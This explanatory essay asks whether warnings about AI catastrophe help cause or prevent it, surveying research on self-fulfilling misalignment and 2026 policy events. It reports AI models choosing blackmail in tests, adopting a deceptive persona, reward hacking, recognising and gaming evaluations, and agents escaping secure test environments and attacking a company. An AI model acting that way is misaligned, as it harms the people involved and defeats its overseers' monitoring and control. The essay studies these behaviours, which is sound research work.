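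The policy that followed doesn't much resemble either text. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, but its main aim is to get other countries to use American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. So the government was promoting a race even though some of its own officials rejected the forecast that is supposed to cause one.

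When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, they said they were trying to predict events accurately, not recommend them. They did not present even the happier ending as a plan, and they invited critics to write other scenarios. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also describes them as predicting a race without endorsing it. In July 2026 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and several colleagues published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rendall and colleagues list among the proposals for international limits on AI.

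These replies explain what the writers intended, but the criticism is about how readers respond. A general could take the American lead seriously and ignore everything about misalignment. The happier ending may encourage this, because the company can slow down only while the United States is ahead. A plan for limiting AI answers the criticism better than a disclaimer does, because it gives a frightened official an alternative to racing.

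### The missile gap

American governments have built weapons because of a false estimate before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies thought it might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Some journalists and senators predicted more, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, the agencies lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was about four.

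By then Kennedy had asked Congress for money to speed up production of the Minuteman and Polaris missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said the country would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He also said that each side's buildup had driven the other's. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, roughly a decade later than predicted.

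McNamara's admission is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between a forecast and a policy, because he had helped decide how many missiles to build. But the false estimate did not start the programme. President Eisenhower had begun work on Minuteman and Polaris before Kennedy's campaign, and the air force wanted thousands of missiles for its own reasons. The feared nuclear war didn't happen, although the two countries came close in 1962, when Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly because he had few that could reach America from Soviet soil.

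Better information would have led the United States to build less during the missile gap, because Americans in 1960 believed they were behind when they were well ahead. This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose model compares knowledge with ignorance rather than with false belief. If American officials are now wrong about how hard China is racing, better information could make them more careful by showing that their lead was large, or less careful by showing that China was close behind.

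### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Trump wrote in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his policies have been less consistent. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that around the time of the AI Action Plan his administration let Nvidia resume selling some AI chips to China, which annoyed national security experts. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently tried to race. The administration tightened the restrictions again in November 2026.

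Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) lists the main disputes, including chip sales and American accusations that Chinese companies copy American models. Officials also had to consider how to keep either side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents, but the summit produced no major breakthrough.

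They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's dangers and said that AI must always remain under human control. The same day, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed to set minimum safety standards, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention this.

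*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting despite new chip restrictions and the resignation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. Both governments are competing hard over chips but have started to discuss accidents, so their behaviour fits neither an all-out race nor a truce.

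### Would there be a race without the talk?

American AI companies would compete fiercely even if nobody mentioned China. OpenAI's founders started it as a rival to Google, and AI companies now compete for customers, staff and chips. China wants AI to grow its economy and cope with an ageing population. Armies want it for intelligence, drones and cyberattacks, none of which requires superintelligence. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, though the 2024 request was only about 0.2 percent of its total budget request.

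Many people who promote the race don't believe that AI threatens humanity. Marc Andreessen has written that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese dominance. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, when he was trying to avoid regulation after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use the arms race story to weaken rules at home and abroad. They could keep using it even if warnings of extinction stopped.

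Talk of a race doesn't always persuade people, however. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch.

Talking about a danger can also help governments restrain it. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit. If so, the warnings contributed to the agreement on AI incidents. During the Cold War, fear of nuclear accidents led the United States to share information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. Each side was safer if the other kept control of its bombs, just as each side is now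 safer if the other keeps control of AI systems that might escape.

Much therefore depends on which claim officials believe. They have a reason to race if they think the winner will rule the world, but winning is worth much less, and they have a reason to stop, if they think whoever builds superintelligence may lose control of it. Aschenbrenner made both claims, and an ambitious government can easily remember only the first. Even a government that remembers both may race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was worse.

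The evidence that American talk has changed Chinese behaviour is still thin. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes how American restrictions provoke Chinese retaliation, which leads to more restrictions. But China is responding to the loss of chips, which would hurt its companies whatever the Americans said about AGI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in 2025. The plan opens by saying that the United States is racing for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at one meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

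## Can AI systems become dangerous by learning from texts that say they will be?

A warning about AI could change how a language model behaves even if no one believed it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. That text includes decades of science fiction about computers that turn on people, and essays by Yudkowsky and others who expect real AI systems to do so. Developers later train the model to act as an AI assistant, and in that role it may follow the pattern in those texts.

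Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models behave badly partly because their training text describes AI systems as behaving badly. It is the most literal version of the argument that predicting catastrophe helps cause it, and it would meet Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy if the predictions were false when people first made them. Dario Amodei takes the hypothesis seriously. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a forum post named after the term for fictions that become real, quotes him calling doomerism "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" and discussing how stories of rebellious AI could lead models to rebel.

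Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, set out the hypothesis that AI models can learn bad behaviour from texts predicting it in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). He had noticed that the bad behaviour researchers find in models often resembles what people predicted years earlier in blog posts and papers. The models may have learned the behaviour from those predictions, but the predictions may also simply have been right, or researchers may find only what they look for. Turner wanted researchers to test the hypothesis, and AI companies to act quickly if the tests confirmed it. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he said it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

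There was already some evidence for this. In 2025 Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents about reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score on a task. The documents discussed Claude's tendency to cheat but didn't show how to do it. Models cheated more if the documents described Claude as a habitual cheat, and less if they described it as honest. But the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, points out in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that the cheating dropped sharply after any further training aimed at the model's behaviour.

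A more worrying case involved a real product, Claude 4. During training, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published safety research, according to Transformer. Anthropic thought this was probably because transcripts from that research had got into the training data, and it had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. The transcripts showed an earlier Claude model behaving deceptively, so they described something much more like the new model than a novel about a killer robot would.

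### Four models and what they learned about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in the text about AI they learned from.

The baseline model learned from ordinary web text. For the second model, the team used a list of terms to filter out documents that discussed AI or portrayed other intelligent non-human characters unflatteringly. The third model learned from the ordinary text plus millions of computer-written documents in which AI systems choose to do harm. The fourth had similar documents in which AI systems consider doing harm and decide against it. These extra documents, which included mock news articles, research papers and film plots, made up about 1 percent of the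 training text.

The team then asked each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In a question based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model must design its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' instructions or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. For 2,671 of the questions, the team had produced matching documents, an average of about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the models apply what they learned to new situations.

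| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples, the closest thing in the experiment to extra warnings, had a small effect. They totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, equivalent to roughly 400,000 essays of 10,000 words each. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent on the questions they matched and did not raise it on the others. Both rates are close to the 50 percent expected from a model choosing at random.

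The filtered model supports the hypothesis more strongly, because its results were better on both sets of questions. But the filter flagged more than 9 percent of the pretraining text and removed writing about AI in general, which would include product news and programming advice as well as predictions of catastrophe. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the warnings. The filtered model also knew much less about AI, and may have answered differently for that reason. The good examples made by far the largest difference, even though the fourth model had also learned from all the ordinary web text about dangerous AI.

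The team then gave all four models the same training to turn them from text predictors into chatbots. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline model made the misaligned choice 34 percent of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9 percent of the time. The model trained on bad examples now did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. The result depended on timing, though, because some models that saw the bad examples only near the end of pretraining stayed worse than the baseline after the chatbot training.

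That training may also hide what a model learned earlier without removing it. According to a forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, the finished models drifted back towards their earlier rates of misaligned choices when the team trained them further on harmless material. This is a reason not to dismiss the hypothesis just because today's chatbots are usually polite.

These results all come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the team had the resources for only one training run per mixture. A model that picks the wrong answer to a question about designing a successor is still far from being able to design one.

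OpenAI repeated part of the experiment in March 2026 with a much stronger model, similar to its reasoning model o4-mini (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*). Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On the original questions, the copies ranked in the order the hypothesis predicts, but the gaps were smaller.

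The pattern mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. In conversations, the copy with bad examples usually behaved as well as the copy with good ones, and both did at least as well as the copy with neither. The good examples helped more in a test of blackmail, and the bad examples helped more in a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. In tasks where the model acted on its own, the three copies were about equal on average. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make a model more familiar with misbehaviour, which helps it learn good behaviour more efficiently later. If so, text about dangerous AI can make a model safer. But the researchers added a fairly small amount of text, and only after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't settle how a large amount of science fiction in the pretraining data affects a model.

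### Why did Claude choose blackmail?

The best-known examples of models acting like fictional villains come from tests that Anthropic published in 2025, including blackmail tests like the one that legislative staff cited in the case for California's SB 53. In one version, the model handles an organisation's email and has the goal of serving American interests. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose an employee's affair. In a typical transcript, the model called the blackmail "an ethical gray area" and concluded that its goal justified it.

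*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for this behaviour in Claude 4. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by mistake, or the model might have picked it up from training on other tasks, such as programming. The third explanation is that the safety training had gaps, where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, and the model had little practice behaving well while using tools such as email. They think Claude treated the prompt in the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would.

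In a related test, where an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is some evidence that safety training had shaped a character called Claude without changing the model's general picture of AI systems. But the model also misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so the name can't fully explain the misbehavior.

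The researchers also tried to change that general picture. They generated stories in which AI systems behave well, none specifically about blackmail, and trained a model on them before teaching it to chat. Misbehaviour fell significantly. Training on a larger collection of positive stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

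Kutasov and colleagues count this last result as evidence against the first two explanations, along with the fact that even the untreated model improved during reinforcement learning. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they used only exercises meant to make the model harmless in this experiment. The results are therefore little help in determining whether practice at programming or other tasks had taught Claude 4 to pursue its goals ruthlessly.

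The success of the stories doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail either, because a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. The team also trained Claude on conversations in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the model explains what it thinks the person should do. These conversations had nothing to do with how AI systems behave in fiction, yet about 3 million tokens of them reduced the rate of misbehaviour in a set of three tests from 22 percent to about 1 percent.

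Even if Claude was falling back on pretraining, the relevant text may not have been about AI. Secret affairs, threatened characters and incriminating emails are common in thrillers about people. To identify the cause, researchers would have to train a capable model without stories and warnings about AI and then give it the blackmail test. Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest, but it was too weak to work with email. Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame science fiction, and writing a film about a murderous robot is different from claiming that AI will cause a catastrophe.

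Claude models since Opus 4.5 have scored zero on the blackmail test and the tests run alongside it, though Anthropic acknowledges that the models might still do harm in situations the tests don't cover.

### What later experiments found

In May 2026, Li, Wichers and colleagues showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical final training can adopt different values if they first learn from different documents about how they should behave. Later that year, several groups studied how strongly descriptions in training text affect a model's behaviour and how easily further training can override that effect.

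Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in models of up to about 110 billion parameters. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about an invented world of trading ships, where dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules even when it costs them money. Then they trained it on 8,192 practical examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour profit, the figure fell to 13 percent. The model could still recite the charter, and its answers expressed a preference for rules over profit.

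If 164 examples can override millions of words, writing uplifting stories about AI is an unreliable way to make it safe. Developers can probably also override the harmful effects of pessimistic writing. But the examples they use may themselves reward bad behaviour, perhaps without the developers noticing.

The evidence conflicts on when good examples should be added to training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them near the end of pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that it was essential to start early. They inserted short moral reflections, written in the voice of an AI assistant, into about a tenth of the documents used to train models of up to 3 billion parameters. When the reflections appeared from the start, the larger model chose the misaligned action in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less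 often than an ordinary model. When they appeared only near the end, it did no better than the ordinary model. A model trained with only a filter for harmful text also did no better. That filter removed violent and toxic material of every kind, so the result doesn't contradict the benefit of removing text about AI.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) compared the effects of using different texts for the last 500 million tokens of a small model's pretraining. The texts were critiques explaining what is wrong with an unsafe answer to a harmful request, general discussion of how AI ought to behave, and several kinds of ordinary text. After basic chat training, all the models refused harmful requests about equally often. Later training lowered their refusal rates, by 24 points for the model that had learned from the critiques and 32 points for a model that had learned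 from web text. General discussion of AI behaviour gave little or no protection against this decline.

Stories about rogue AI can also be useful if developers present the behaviour as an exception. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues, the same group that ran the four-model experiment, invented a word for a special research mode and trained a model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in that mode. They then trained the model to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice while telling it that it was in that mode. Outside the mode, it misbehaved in 17 percent of a broad set of tests, compared with 41 percent for a model that got the same instructions but not the documents. The method worked in a model with 120 billion parameters but not reliably in a smaller and a larger one. A simpler technique, telling the model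 during training that it is supposed to give harmful advice, worked at least as well.

Some experiments of this kind may exaggerate how much documents influence a model. Researchers often save money by training a finished chatbot on invented documents instead of including them in pretraining. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* that this makes models more credulous about unrelated claims. One model gave Harry Potter a 1 percent chance of being real before such training and 55 percent afterwards. Such a model may also be unusually ready to believe that it is a villain. The problem doesn't affect the four models that Tice's group trained from scratch.

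Researchers disagree about whether pretraining will matter more or less in future systems. AI Futures Project expects it to matter less, because companies are spending a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue success and treat rules as obstacles. Geodesic Research, which ran the four-model experiment, now also thinks that long reinforcement learning may be the most critical source of misalignment, but still hopes that good pretraining can help models resist it. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Evan Hubinger worries that once models begin to think of themselves as superhuman, they may draw on what people have written about superhuman AI, which is far more negative than writing about helpful chatbots.

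### Should developers remove warnings from the training data?

Turner's hypothesis has led some people to say that those who fear AI should stop writing about it. One reader of *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* predicted that others would use it as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against "silly doomers". Another thought websites that discuss misalignment had a responsibility to block the programs that collect training data.

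Asking writers not to publish pessimistic predictions about AI would achieve very little. AI Futures Project calls any single piece of writing a drop in the ocean, and the small effect of 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples supports this. AI companies choose their training data, so they can leave out a pessimistic essay without anyone suppressing it. Text about a particular model, like the transcripts that affected Claude 4, may be an exception, but Anthropic could have kept those transcripts out of its training data.

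Turner suggests that AI companies could filter out text that portrays powerful AI as hostile, or label it so that the model learns to treat it as a bad example. They could also add many stories about AI systems that behave well. Filtering works only if it catches about 90 percent of the unwanted text, according to Transformer, while a model that learns from labels may recognise similar text that nobody labelled.

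Filtering also has drawbacks. A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* pointed out that the text a filter would remove contains much of what a model can learn about whether an AI's actions are good or bad. A model that has never come across the idea of reward hacking may be slower to try cheating, but if it happens to cheat during training and is rewarded, it has no reason to recognise cheating as something to avoid. The commenter thought such a model would be more likely to become misaligned and less likely to correct itself. It would presumably also be less useful to researchers studying misalignment.

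The case for filtering is much stronger for technical details of how people monitor and test AI. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a misaligned model without this information would have to work out for itself how to get around security measures, and might make mistakes that give it away. Redwood found that, in some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4 inferred that it was being tested less than 10 percent of the time, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, explicitly mentioned this more than 80 percent of the time. Redwood thought this was probably because Sonnet 4.5 had encountered such tests during training. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, regardless of what it has learned from science fiction. Tice and colleagues also think developers may need to filter out detailed discussions of monitoring, but they would keep general writing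 about misalignment, add context to it and train models on many more examples of AI behaving well.

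## Do warnings prevent what they predict, and does any of this bear on whether they are true?

Developers who filter their training data because of Turner's hypothesis are trying to make his prediction fail. If they succeed, nobody will see the behaviour he worried about, and some people will conclude that his worry was unfounded. This makes self-defeating prophecies harder to study than bank runs. Researchers can interview depositors and read court records after a rumour brings down a bank, but a disaster that people prevented can look just like one that was never going to happen.

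### Two disasters that didn't happen

For decades programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s engineers and consultants warned that payrolls, banks and power stations might fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. The Commerce Department estimated that American companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little broke, and many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax.

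One way to check whether a warning prevented harm is to compare countries that prepared with countries that did little. Italy, Russia and South Korea started their Y2K repairs late and spent little, yet they too had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin later used comparisons like this to argue that much of the money spent on Y2K was wasted, and that many organisations could have fixed faults as they appeared. But the comparison is imperfect, because an Italian firm that did nothing may still have run software that its American supplier had already repaired.

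Tests before 2000 and failures in systems that people missed give better evidence that the Y2K fault was real. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at a Michigan car plant, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women in early 2000, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Some of the repairs therefore prevented harm, but the people who predicted months of blackouts would probably have been wrong even without the repairs.

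The warning about the ozone layer is a clearer success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over one Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which they later tightened into a near-total ban.

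Scientists could measure every step in between. CFC levels in the air stopped rising and then fell, and the ozone layer stopped thinning. In 2018 researchers noticed that one of the gases was falling more slowly than it should, and they later traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. Emissions dropped again after this became public. A team led by NASA scientists estimated in 2009 that, without controls, two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. That figure comes from a model, but scientists had tested its chemistry piece by piece.

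A warning can be right about the cause and still get important things wrong, such as the place and timing. Molina and Rowland did not foresee a hole over Antarctica, and the ozone loss there came much faster than anyone had expected.

For AI, the lesson is to write down in advance what a precaution should change. A company that adds a safeguard against agents escaping from tests can run the same model with and without it and count the successful escapes. If the safeguard makes no difference, the people who asked for it can't take credit for a later year without escapes. This method works for small failures, but they may not resemble a large one, and a global catastrophe would leave no unprepared country for comparison. Acting on the ozone warning was also fairly cheap because a few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas AI companies have no harmless substitute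 to sell.

### What have AI companies held back?

Between September 2023 and May 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework, a document listing dangerous abilities and the protections a model with them would need. The frameworks have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra security and filters because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody knows whether the filters have stopped an attack.

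The frameworks are weaker when they would require a company to stop. In the first version of its framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its protections were not ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping would achieve little if its rivals carried on. Restricting who can use a finished model has proved easier. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

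Many of these decisions were responses to something engineers had seen a model do. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. Someone unconcerned about human extinction might have paused too. Earlier warnings may still have helped by leading companies to assign people to look for such behaviour, but they don't explain the whole delay.

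### The pacing plan of September 2026

The most ambitious attempt to slow AI began on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated group, which made him worry that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He thought the 2023 letter calling for a pause had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

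He proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first.

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the heads of three rival companies endorsed it within nine hours. That night David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

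AI companies that agree to slow down together run a legal risk. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains their argument that when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than they would under competition, customers get less for their money, much as they do when rivals fix prices. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer used a claim of catastrophe to oppose a coordinated slowdown, saying AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety.

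Safety would not by itself be a defense for the companies' agreement, if there was one. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court said such arguments belonged before Congress. But three executives praising an essay on social media is weak evidence of a binding deal, and courts usually require more than similar statements from competitors.

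Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, saying strong rules would bankrupt the companies asking for them.

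On 29 September Trump instead had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a one-page White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump described it as "morally binding", which means a company can break it without paying a fine. Amodei called it a start, while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

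Anthropic did keep its first promise when it agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. But in its share filing that month, the company said that the rest of the pacing plan had to cover the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan in the filing and says that without it the company will lose to its rivals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) also criticized the company's lobbying, judging that a leaked bill it had drafted would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Amodei has since argued that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

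Amodei announced the next measures on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop better ones. Amodei recommended that a law set this wait at 60 to 90 days.

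The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks the companies should stop altogether, was appalled by the shorter figure. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, and only if research stopped during each wait, whereas in practice engineers would keep working with the previous model. On the same generous assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is roughly the extra time Amodei said in September could make a real difference. By Amodei's own standard, then, the wait Anthropic has adopted is several times too short.

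Anthropic's reason is competition. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a lot when American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Amodei also set a limit on joint action, because he thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead China. Competition probably mattered more than the lawsuit, since Anthropic chose to wait 14 days even though the plaintiffs don't object to a company waiting 90 days on its own.

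The warnings and the incidents of that summer therefore led to a few weeks' delay at one company, many security repairs and some outside scrutiny. The repairs may be the most valuable of these results, though nobody will know which of the 18,000 vulnerabilities an intruder would have used.

### Do catastrophe scenarios forget that people react?

Many forecasts of AI catastrophe contain little about efforts like these. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička makes this complaint about scenarios in which humanity loses control slowly, and concentrates on two. In one, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. In the other, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI gradually replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and institutions stop serving human interests.

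Jedlička objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, people lose their jobs and their influence but hardly ever strike, riot or vote for someone who promises to ban the machines. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička expects societies to split, with workers and investors who depend on AI defending it against people it has displaced.

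He calls the turning point a "social singularity". The technological singularity is the supposed moment when AI begins to improve beyond human control. A social singularity would come when people expected that moment strongly enough to redirect the technology, which could happen years earlier. Talk of the technological singularity may then be self-defeating, because it mobilises the people who prevent it.

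The paper is right that a forecast that leaves out human reactions is incomplete. But it can still be useful if its author means it to describe what will happen unless somebody acts, which is how many people read the ozone calculations. Jedlička also doesn't say how to estimate how strong the reaction will be. The loom breakers lost, and he concedes that people may ignore warnings about AI, or that a government might crush a revolt and entrench the existing order.

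To work, a backlash would also have to come before people lost their leverage. Strikes work because employers need workers, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes and labour. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI has removed that need. Events in autumn 2026 show that an early reaction is possible, but a 14-day wait and a voluntary accord fall well short of redirecting the technology.

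### A useful claim can still be true

Critics often move from the observation that a warning benefits the person who gives it to the conclusion that it is false. A dentist earns money by telling patients that they have cavities, and many of them do. What a listener should do with interested testimony is give it less weight, and it is possible to say how much less. By Bayes' rule:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it isn't)

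To use invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and then hears a warning from an executive whose company profits from alarm. He might give that warning with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.125, so her estimate should rise to about 11 percent. If the speaker is an engineer who must give up a good job to say the same thing, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.05. The ratio is then 10, and her estimate should rise from 10 percent to about 53 percent. Discounting the executive's warning completely would leave her estimate at 10 percent, which has to rest on other evidence, such as how models behave in tests. His warning should lower her estimate only if executives are more likely to give it when the danger isn't real.

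If warnings of catastrophe make a catastrophe more likely, the danger is greater than it would have been without them. In the harmful version of the toy example, the warning raised the risk from 10 percent to 12.5 percent. A critic can fairly blame the forecaster for the extra 2.5 percentage points, but the increase gives no one a reason to worry less.

A critic who blames the predictions for making AI dangerous still needs a separate argument for optimism, for example that AI systems will stay easy to control or that the panic will pass. Merton's bank was sound until the rumour started, and perhaps AI would also be safe if nobody had predicted disaster. But the predictions have been public for decades, and pointing out that a run began with a false rumour doesn't return the withdrawn money to the bank.

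If warnings lead companies to take enough care and nothing terrible happens, this will not show whether the danger was real. A forecaster who claims credit for every year without a catastrophe has made a prediction that no evidence could count against.

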